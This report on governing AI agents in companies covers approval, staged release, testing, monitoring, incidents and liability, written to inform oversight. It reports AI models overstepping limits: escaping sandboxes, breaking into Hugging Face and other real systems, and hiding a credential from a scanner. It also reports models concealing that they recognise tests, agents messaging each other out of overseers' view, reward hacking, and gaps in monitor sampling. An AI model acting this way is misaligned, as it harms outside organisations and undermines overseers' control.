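The best argument for human approval is that people know what they want. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, the most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky command. A rule engine can recognise a dangerous command, but it usually can't detect that the agent has solved the wrong problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants' idea of a correct result also shifted during a task, and they expect human review to remain important even as models improve.

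A person can also find out things not in any system. The clerk who sees that Harlow's bank details changed six days ago can phone someone at Harlow. Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The argument against approval is that it often gives the company somebody to blame without making the action safer. A reviewer who handles 200 requests a day and approves one fraudulent payment will appear in the log as the person who authorised it, even though the company chose the agent, set the workload and designed the request. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that the usual summaries of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability". Approvers can share the illusion. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under every design, including the one in which 60% of the out-of-scope actions went through. *When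 Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) separates the power to stop an action from an organisation's duty to answer for it, and an approval button provides at most the power to stop.

This criticism is fair wherever the approver lacks the time, the evidence or the authority to refuse. In those cases the company would do better to remove the approval point and narrow the agent's permissions. Even when the approver has all three, the requests have to fit into the hours available. Someone who can concentrate on approvals for four hours a day can decide 80 requests at three minutes each. If the company's agents produce 200 requests a day, it needs at least two more such people, or it has to stop the agents from taking some of those actions.

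## Testing, gradual rollout and monitoring

A manager who decides 80 approval requests a day will probably not notice that an agent gets one kind of request wrong every time. Tests can reveal such a pattern before anyone depends on the agent, and monitoring can reveal it afterwards. But if a company releases the agent to everyone at once after testing, the agent gets full access when the company knows least about it. A staged release grants access in steps, and the company decides beforehand what evidence it needs for each step.

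### A release in stages

Suppose the wholesaler took its leave agent out of service after the August mistakes and now wants to bring it back. The plan might look like this:

| Stage | Users | Access | Evidence needed to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | None | A copy of the leave system | No wrong record in 30 runs of each of 60 tasks |
| Trial | 50 office staff | Drafts changes for a clerk to enter | 150 drafts in a row without a mistake |
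| More access | The same 50 | Edits records, by at most five days per request | 150 edits in a row without a mistake |
| More users | Some warehouse staff, then everyone | The same | Three months without passing a limit |

In January, the reviewers asked the agent 200 questions and read its answers. Now that the agent can edit records, testers should check the record as well as the reply, because the agent may confirm five days of leave but enter fifteen. They can compare the copy of the leave system before and after each task to see whether the agent changed the right record by the right amount and changed nothing else. They should also check which tools the agent called, because if it never looked up the employee's balance, it may have reached the right result by luck.

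Some tests should introduce faults on purpose. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest delayed responses, contradictory tool results and malformed messages. For the leave agent, testers could make the leave system save a booking but report an error. If the agent tries again without checking, the system deducts the same days from the employee's leave twice.

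After 150 drafts without a mistake, the wholesaler can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 2% (3 ÷ 150), provided the drafts are independent and typical. A 2% error rate would be far too high for an agent that pays invoices, but the personnel department can correct most mistakes in leave entries the next day. The result covers only office staff. Warehouse workers have shifts and different rules, so the last stage starts with a few of them. After the trial, each stage widens either the agent's access or the group of users, never both, which makes it easier to explain a rise in errors.

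The wholesaler also needs limits that send the agent back a stage. A single edit to the record of anyone other than the person asking should trigger this. Other limits can be based on counts. If the agent normally carries unused leave into the next year for two people a week, and these requests are independent, a limit of seven a week would be reached by chance about once every four years. The August error would probably have reached that limit as soon as warehouse staff heard about it. The limit would have to be higher at the end of the leave year, when requests bunch up. Running time and spending need limits too. Marín and Chaudhary cite a laboratory trial in which agents got stuck in loops for nine days.

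An organisation can restrict an agent that passes a limit instead of shutting it down. The leave agent, for example, could go back to drafting, so employees would still get their holidays booked while somebody looked for the fault.

Staged release also helps with a problem that has kept many agents out of use. Reid and colleagues found that risk assessors often refuse to approve an agent for real work because nobody can list everything it might do. They suggest that an organisation might treat the agent more like an apprentice, who earns trust through a record of good work, though they note that the comparison is imperfect because nobody can discipline an AI or hold it accountable.

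### Changes that call for a new review

The wholesaler's January approval went out of date because nobody thought of the later changes as large. A written list of triggers takes that judgement away from the person making the change. The leave agent's list might be:

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier retires the current model | All the tests, then a short trial |
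| Tool | The agent can now cancel bookings, or an update alters an existing tool | Tests of every task that could use the tool, then a trial with drafts |
| Data | The agent can read sick notes | Tests for leaks to colleagues and managers |
| Memory | The agent keeps conversations for longer, or shares them between users | Long tests with several users, including some who make false claims |
| Autonomy | The agent stops asking employees to confirm before it saves | The "more access" stage |
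| User group | Agency workers can use the agent | A trial with a few agency workers |
| Connected agents | A payroll agent starts to act on leave entries | Tests of both agents together |

Once the wholesaler has built the copy of the leave system and written the 60 tasks, most of these repeats can be done with some computer time and a few hours of somebody's attention. The initial setup takes much more work, and a company with 200 agents won't do it for every one.

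The list works worst for memory. The wholesaler can review a change to the memory settings, but it can't repeat its tests every time an employee tells the agent something, so only monitoring can cover those small changes. A supplier may also change a model without telling the wholesaler unless the contract requires notice.

### Why a good test result can mislead

One successful run is weak evidence, because an agent may do the same task differently next time. An agent that fails a task in one run out of ten will pass a single test 90% of the time, but will pass 30 in a row only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Even an agent that is right in 99.9% of runs has only about a 17% chance of completing all 1,800 runs in the wholesaler's plan without an error (0.999¹⁸⁰⁰), so testers should read each failure and decide whether it matters before they reject the agent.

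The test environment also goes out of date. A copy of the leave system made in October won't include December's software update. Short tests can miss problems that build up over time. Marín and Chaudhary cite a simulation by Rath of 847 workflows, in which agents' success rate fell by 42% and the decline typically began after 73 interactions. Real agents may not follow that pattern, but a test that stops after 20 interactions would miss it if they did.

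A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, in which case its results no longer predict what it will do at work. Testers can't assume that a model will say when it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests of an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

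Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, for approved organisations only. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has extra safeguards and is available to everyone. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's controlled tests found fewer escapes from the sandbox, an environment meant to isolate an agent from everything else.

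That may be a real improvement, or the model may have behaved better than usual because it detected signs of a test. A count of escapes can't distinguish between these explanations. A controlled test also doesn't show how often the model would overstep its limits in a company's own systems.

A company that buys its models therefore has reason to give more weight to evidence from real work. The wholesaler's 150 drafts are a better guide than another 150 invented tasks because they answer requests from real employees. The permissions that limit the agent to five days per request also hold whether or not the model detects that it is being tested.

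### Teams that do worse than one agent

Even a perfect test of a single agent wouldn't show how it behaves alongside others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with a team of nine on the same jobs, all running on the same model. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

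Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of those 28 to reach 95%. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers measured the share of sepsis cases that each finished program caught.

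In the team, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated most set-ups about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 for the two least capable models.

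However, more capable models don't always make worse teams. On another task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. People in a crowd are less likely to help a stranger than people on their own, because each can leave it to somebody else. The researchers had a model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often. Across the five models, the single agent's programs had a 24-point advantage in the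 sepsis job, which fell to about 4 points when the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. The explanation was much weaker for the news recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

The problem was that nobody was assigned to check whether the whole program was safe. The coding agents were not obviously misbehaving. Most companies want agents to leave other people's files alone, and the least-privilege rule may even require it.

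Reviews by other agents didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety, and neither did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible. A group chat helped, but only with some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for the whole system and name one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis programs back into the single agent's range with every model. It worked less well for the recommender on Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained.

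Anthropic made all five models and supported the work through its fellowship programme. The researchers chose jobs in which safety and cost necessarily conflicted, and they treated the single agent's choice as the right one. That seems reasonable for sepsis, where a missed case was fatal, but a single agent will not always balance safety and cost correctly.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a different arrangement, in which each agent works for a different person and they all draw on the same resource. This is probably closer to what happens in an office. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a team of separate agents with one coordinator that served everyone. They used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba. These are the results in three of the settings for Claude Opus 5, where the separate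 agents could send each other messages:

| Shared resource | Measure of success | Separate agents | One coordinator | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget for AI use | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | A lead agent told to create the most value |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | A known order of priority and a lead that dropped the last change (97%) |
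| A fully booked clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% | Three explicit instructions on booking (95%) |

In the budget setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on the OpenAI and Alibaba models had the opposite fault and stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while those on Opus 5 never did so.

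The fourth setting was a group food order or travel booking, in which one person made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent a message about the request, but in a third to a half of cases it placed the order before the message reached its working text. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with a software check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of them succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun unchanged and 47% when only a lead agent could place the order.

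A lead agent helped in the budget setting, where nobody was setting priorities, but it couldn't fix an order placed before anyone had read the messages. More communication doesn't always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did about 11 points better when they could not message each other and relied on shared patient notes. A company should find out how its own agents fail before it chooses a remedy, and then test that remedy on the whole team.

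The simplest remedy is often to use fewer agents. Paliskara and colleagues cite research in which a single agent often matched a team built on the same model. But a single agent that serves everyone also holds everyone's information. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private details about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions not to. A single shared agent would therefore suit a shared code queue better than confidential salary requests.

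### Linked agents under one organisation's control

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by who governs them. In the easiest case, which they call singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and the channels between them. That organisation can set all the permissions, read all the logs and switch everything off. The researchers' interviews suggest that few companies had deliberately linked agents across different business functions by mid-2026. Agents were more likely to interact by accident, through a shared calendar, document or codebase.

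A company can leave this category without noticing. If a supplier starts using an agent to answer the wholesaler's purchasing agent, the purchasing agent is then dealing with a system the wholesaler can't inspect or stop.

Even when one organisation governs all the agents, information goes missing when one agent hands work to another. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that is accurate but doesn't mention where the contractor lives or which class to book. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the agents had used a form with required fields, the booking agent would have found "departure airport" empty and asked for it.

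A form doesn't help if the information in it is false. In mid-2025, four agents in AI Village, a public experiment, were organising an event together. One of them, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent looked for the list and created an empty file with a suitable name. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for its contents, while people repeatedly told them there was no list. Labels showing who created a file and from what source would have made the mistake easier to spot.

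Agreement between agents can be equally misleading. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. A company that has three agents vote on an invoice should therefore use different models and hide each agent's answer from the others until all three have voted.

The framework recommends testing linked agents in an isolated copy of the real set-up, starting with few agents and a small set of possible actions, and expanding both as the results justify it. Somebody should also check the final result against the original request, as well as checking that each agent completed its part. That check would have addressed the main weakness of the sepsis teams. Reid and colleagues present their controls as options and don't rank them by measured effect, so a company still has to find out which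 ones work for its own agents.

### Monitoring and logs

Once agents are at work, people can't read everything they do. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one AI model monitors another by reading its actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. The monitor can then block an action or call a person. This is useful, but companies shouldn't depend on it alone. AISI's staff have tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible in their tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

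Reasoning text is also an unreliable account of what an agent did, because a model may write one plan and follow another. A log of actions is better evidence. To reconstruct what happened when the leave agent changed T. Reyes's record, an investigator would need to know:

- which agent and run made the change, for whom, and when
- the versions of the model and instructions, and every stored memory the agent read
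- each tool call, with its parameters and result
- each message to or from another agent, and what the receiving agent took it to mean
- any decision by a rule or an approver
- the record's contents before the change

Companies often forget the last item until they need to undo something. Reid and colleagues suggest recording how the receiving agent interpreted a message. In the Sydney example, the message was accurate, and only a record of the booking agent's assumption that the traveller was an executive would have explained the ticket.

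Even a complete log may not show a single cause. In August, the employee's false claim, the memory, the new model and the editing tool all contributed. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and more detail in the log would not reduce it to one faulty step. They recommend asking reviewers to reconstruct a sample of finished tasks from the logs, and measuring how long this takes and how often they are right. That way, an organisation can discover unreadable logs before an emergency.

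Logs can also miss actions completely, as Microsoft's main audit log did when Copilot opened files. Microsoft could check for misuse only because a separate system had recorded the same activity. Other companies should keep a second record that doesn't depend on the agent's own software. For example, if the leave system's own list of edits shows 41 by the agent in a week and the agent's log shows 40, somebody should look for the missing one. Comparing the totals takes a few minutes, and software can do it every night.

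Detailed logs create a privacy risk, because the leave agent's log will record employees' illnesses, bereavements and family problems. Few people should be able to read it, and the wholesaler should delete entries once it no longer needs them for investigations or legal reasons.

### When an agent causes harm

Suppose a payroll clerk notices the extra leave at five o'clock on a Friday. Somebody on duty needs the authority to stop the agent without calling a meeting. If the agent has started others, stopping it may leave them running, so Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent also automatically shut down every agent below it. They also suggest giving each agent a time limit, so that any agent the shutdown misses will still stop.

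The IT department then withdraws the agent's credentials, even if the agent seems to have stopped. Someone should save the logs, the instructions and the agent's memory before any repairs begin. If an administrator clears the memory first, the false claim about warehouse leave disappears, and nobody will be able to explain why the agent added the days.

Undoing the damage takes longer. Restoring the whole leave system from a July backup would remove the extra days, but it would also erase every genuine booking since then. The personnel department would instead have to use the log to find the entries the agent made because of the false claim and reverse only those. But a worker who has already taken the ten days can't give them back, and one who has paid for flights because of the agent's answer has a fair complaint. The wholesaler may decide it is cheaper and kinder to let them keep the leave.

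In 2026, agents in one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests acted against real people outside the test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes AISI's response. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs the tests and their surroundings. In October it announced that it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing, and it set out the work that remained. A company that switches off an agent could likewise set the conditions for restarting it before people start pressing for its return.

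The wholesaler should add the August case to its 60 test tasks, so that no later version of the agent can go live without handling an employee's false claim correctly. It should also check whether other agents share the same memory or model, and ask why nobody noticed the extra leave sooner. It will have to learn mostly from its own mistakes because, as Reid and colleagues point out, public databases of AI incidents record harms only once they become public, so they miss the subtler failures that companies find and fix internally. The mistakes a clerk corrects in the agent's drafts during the trial are worth recording because they show how the agent fails before it has harmed anyone.

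## How AI developers govern their own agents

Companies seldom publish what their agents got wrong, but two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, did so at length in 2026. Both use new models as agents on their own code and research before the public can use them. A review tied to public release therefore comes after a model is already in use inside the company, and a model built only for internal research may never get such a review.

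### How much work their agents do

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase, according to Tom's Hardware. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Research has sped up much less. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that AI makes its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Agents also do much of the research at OpenAI and write much of the code at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

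Some of this code may be used to train, test or monitor the next model, so a mistake in it could weaken the checks on later models. Few agents at ordinary companies pose this risk.

### Where the reviews fall

A model starts to act long before its release. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, it attempts tasks with tools, and a grader rewards it for success. Testers then measure what it can do, sometimes with safeguards turned off so that they see its full ability. Staff usually start using it before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Together with the company's other documents from that year, it gives this timeline:

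| Stage | What the model can reach | OpenAI's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Tools in an isolated environment | No internet connection; monitoring; safety documents before a run continues (proposed) |
| Ability tests | Much the same, with some safeguards off | Isolation; monitoring; staff on call who can stop a test |
| Internal use | The company's code and research systems | Alignment tests; limited access; monitoring that can pause a session |
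| Public release | Customers' systems | Advice from a safety group and a decision by company leaders; safeguards against misuse |

Alignment means that a model pursues what its developer and users intend. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI's training stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has got online, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

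The release decision is the oldest of these checks. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. Models with "High" capability need safeguards before deployment, but only those that reach the more dangerous "Critical" level also need them during development.

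OpenAI now wants formal review to start much earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The company was still working on a framework for this in September 2026. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This arrangement comes closer to the "effective challenge" that bank regulators ask for than an internal group whose advice leaders can reject does, though OpenAI still provides the workplace and the access.

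### What internal use revealed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to it and monitored what it did. In one task, the model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The rules of the public benchmark it was working on required participants to post results on GitHub, and the model followed those rules instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment to do so, whereas earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

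In another task, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, as in Kaptein and colleagues' example of the database and the email. OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole execution path and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, though OpenAI gave no catch rate. It judged the missed actions to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious evasion.

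This is a good example of staged release, because few people had access and OpenAI could withdraw it. But the tests before internal use had missed the problem, so the company relied on monitoring to find it.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system. Probes check the model's internal activity for warning signs, and another model reviews its work. An agent then investigates, and further automated checks run, before people respond.

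Anthropic's measures include reviewing records of its internal coding agents, scanning infrastructure code before anyone merges it, and restricting the most autonomous agents. Until recently, the company read only part of the agents' traffic. ai.rud.is (2026) lists the sampling rates in the company's August Risk Report, including 25% for tool calls with a significant effect in common coding-agent set-ups. At that rate, a random sample would miss a single bad call 75% of the time. If an agent made ten bad calls, the monitor would have a 94% chance of reading at least one (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Sampling can therefore reveal repeated bad calls, but it is a weak defence against a single disastrous one, especially if the monitor reads the record afterwards.

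### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, which they were taking in what OpenAI believed was a sealed environment. They reached company credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories.

Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release, so a review tied to public release wouldn't have covered it. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol. Both ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

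OpenAI's later technical report shows how many warnings came before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get online; around the same time, an internal team notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that they needn't stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline |
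| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get online again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having detected and stopped the intrusion, makes it public |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to link its own agents to the intrusion |

OpenAI's first announcement correctly said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but the team made the connection a week after the intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face had published. Detection had worked reasonably well in June, when an alert reached people who traced it to the right test but then let the test continue. The agents had also been leaving each other messages through a shared internal service. Staff had seen signs of this, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp its significance.

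Tasks that no model had ever solved made matters worse. They made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating or for probing their surroundings when the proper tools didn't work.

OpenAI published its account of the safeguards for long-running agents on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the break-in. It had deliberately left those safeguards off during the cybersecurity test.

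OpenAI shut down the prototype and related models and tightened the isolation of its research systems. It also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and tests, aiming to cover every model that has tools. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

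OpenAI says its new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The designers had already studied that case, so the result is little evidence of how the monitor would handle the next one. A new rule on alerts may matter more. OpenAI expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, the June responders would have had to justify letting the test run instead of having to justify stopping it.

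### What Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

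Anthropic had told three models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environment, had left the connection open. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but carried on and, in the most serious case, gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible improvement in newer models but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

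Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. The true figure would vary from test to test, because not every environment had an open connection.

Anthropic's explanation changed over the following month. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By the end of August, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it was blaming poor operational security and two faults in the models: reasoning that protected a convenient belief, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. (By then the UK AI Security Institute had reported the incident in its own tests, which also involved Mythos 5.)

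Anthropic had spent the spring tightening security and extending its monitoring of internal agents, but it wrote that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by other firms. It had mostly monitored evaluations by reviewing a sample of the records afterwards. It paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and some of its riskier training, and built a monitor that can block an attempt to leave a test environment before the action takes effect. It now asks outside testers to confirm that the environment is sealed before every test, tell the model what is off limits, and check that each task has a solution.

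Human reviewers had been struggling too. By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes to them for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the task environments then in use. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because reviewers dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms.

### The research exemption in European law

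The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission says only that it has asked for information and is assessing the replies. It asked because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews.

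Some lawyers doubt that the EU's AI Act covers either set of incidents, because the Act exempts research and both sets happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources counter that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

Such an exemption has a sensible purpose. Developers need to find out what a model can do before they release it, and a company that fears a fine for every bad result may test less. But the organisations whose systems the agents entered had not agreed to take part in research. If the exemption covers a test even after it spreads to outsiders' systems, the Act would do little to regulate a model that its developer never means to release. The Commission has not yet decided this question.

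### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's release review prevented one model from reaching customers. On 28 September 2026, the company said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

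The release gate worked as it should, because researchers found a fault, someone had the authority to act on it, and the company accepted a delay to a commercial product. OpenAI later released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The case is good evidence that review before release is more than paperwork, but one publicised refusal can't show how many other models should have failed.

The decision protected OpenAI's customers from a persistent agent, but it could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the model involved was never planned for release.

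### What other companies can learn

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. Ordinary companies should be careful about which parts of these cases they apply to themselves.

The incident rates don't apply to a company that buys a released model to process invoices, which is in a much safer position. These agents were instructed to attack computers, ran without customer safeguards, and in OpenAI's case included a model that nobody outside the company could use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its normal set-up for Codex can cut the tendency to break into out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of what it was under the simpler test instructions.

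The wholesaler also has fewer remedies. It can't retrain a model or inspect a model's internal activity, and it can't move 150 engineers to security work, as Anthropic did. It depends more on permissions and on what its supplier tells it.

The failures around the agents are much more familiar. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential for an internal service, and Anthropic and its contractor each misunderstood what the other had set up. Ordinary security practice forbids the first and should catch the second, which gives some support to the view that existing governance is enough. OpenAI says that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain vital. Ordinary practice is less suited to handling agents in separate tests that find a way to leave each other messages.

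A company should therefore treat a test environment as a live system until it has checked that the environment is sealed. If the wholesaler's copy of the leave system can still send email, a test agent could tell real employees they have ten extra days off. Telling the agent it is in a test would not prevent this, and Anthropic's experience suggests that it could make the agent more careless.

Agents also need an acceptable way to fail. A payments agent that can't find a purchase order should be able to report the invoice as unpayable and stop, and the company should count that as a success when it tests the agent. Otherwise the company rewards the agent for finding another way to get the bill paid.

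When another company reports a failure, old logs are worth searching for the same problem. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within a day of starting to look, and the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months.

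## Who answers for what an agent does

OpenAI built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so there was little doubt which company was responsible. An ordinary company's agent usually depends on a software vendor, a model developer and several of the company's own staff. If it causes harm, each can name something somebody else should have done.

### One misdirected email

Suppose the wholesaler's sales staff now use the email agent that the vendor added to their customer database. A sales assistant tells the agent to send the customer list to Harlow for the Christmas mailing, meaning Harlow Print, which prints and posts the wholesaler's catalogue. The agent finds two Harlows among the contacts and chooses the one with the more recent emails. It sends 4,000 customers' names, addresses and order histories to Harlow Packaging, a supplier that would like to sell to those customers directly.

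An agent has no legal personality and owns nothing, as Agent Liability EU, a website on the subject, explains, so the customers can't sue it. Six other parties had some part in what happened:

| Who | What they controlled | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Sales assistant | The wording of the request | Which Harlow was the right one |
| Sales manager, who owns the agent | Its purpose and permissions | It had sent two emails to the wrong people in October |
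| Security team | Limits on what can leave the company by email | The database had an agent, but not that it could attach customer lists |
| Operations director, the accountable executive | Which actions need approval; staff and budget | The agent saved time; nobody had mentioned October |
| Database vendor | The agent's instructions, tools and default settings | Other customers had complained that it guesses between similar names |
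| Model developer | The model's training | The model tends to proceed when it could ask, but nothing about the wholesaler |

The assistant knew the right Harlow and the vendor knew that the agent guessed, but neither knew what the other did. The sales manager, who knew about the October mistakes and could have removed the export tool, has the most to explain of the six. The security team could have blocked any email that carried more than 100 customer records to an unapproved address, and that rule would have worked even if nobody on the team had heard of Harlow. The vendor could have made the agent ask whenever two contacts matched, which would have fixed the problem for all its customers. The assistant's mistake was minor, since a colleague who got the same instruction would probably have asked which Harlow.

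Sending the order histories was a separate fault. Harlow Print needed only names and addresses, so the email would have disclosed too much even if it had gone to the right firm. Here too, the manager or the vendor could have limited what the agent could attach.

### Dividing duties among staff

Singapore's framework for agents is one of the few official guides to this problem. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched it in January 2026, and the IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. It is voluntary guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law by doing so. The MDDI announcement sets out its four parts:

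1. Assess the risks first, choose suitable tasks, and limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy.
2. Make people accountable for the agent, and decide which actions need a person's approval.
3. Use technical controls, tests and monitoring throughout the agent's life.
4. Tell users what the agent can do and train them to use it responsibly.

The IMDA wants organisations to go back through the parts when something goes wrong. After the two misaddressed emails in October, the wholesaler should have returned to the first part and reconsidered whether the agent needed to export customer lists at all.

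In the second part, the IMDA divides the work among four groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, which data they can reach, and how staff should escalate problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it. Security teams set minimum safeguards and regularly attack the agent to find its weaknesses. Users follow the rules, attend training and report faults promptly. By this division, the operations director is also partly responsible, because there was no set way to escalate the October reports beyond the sales manager.

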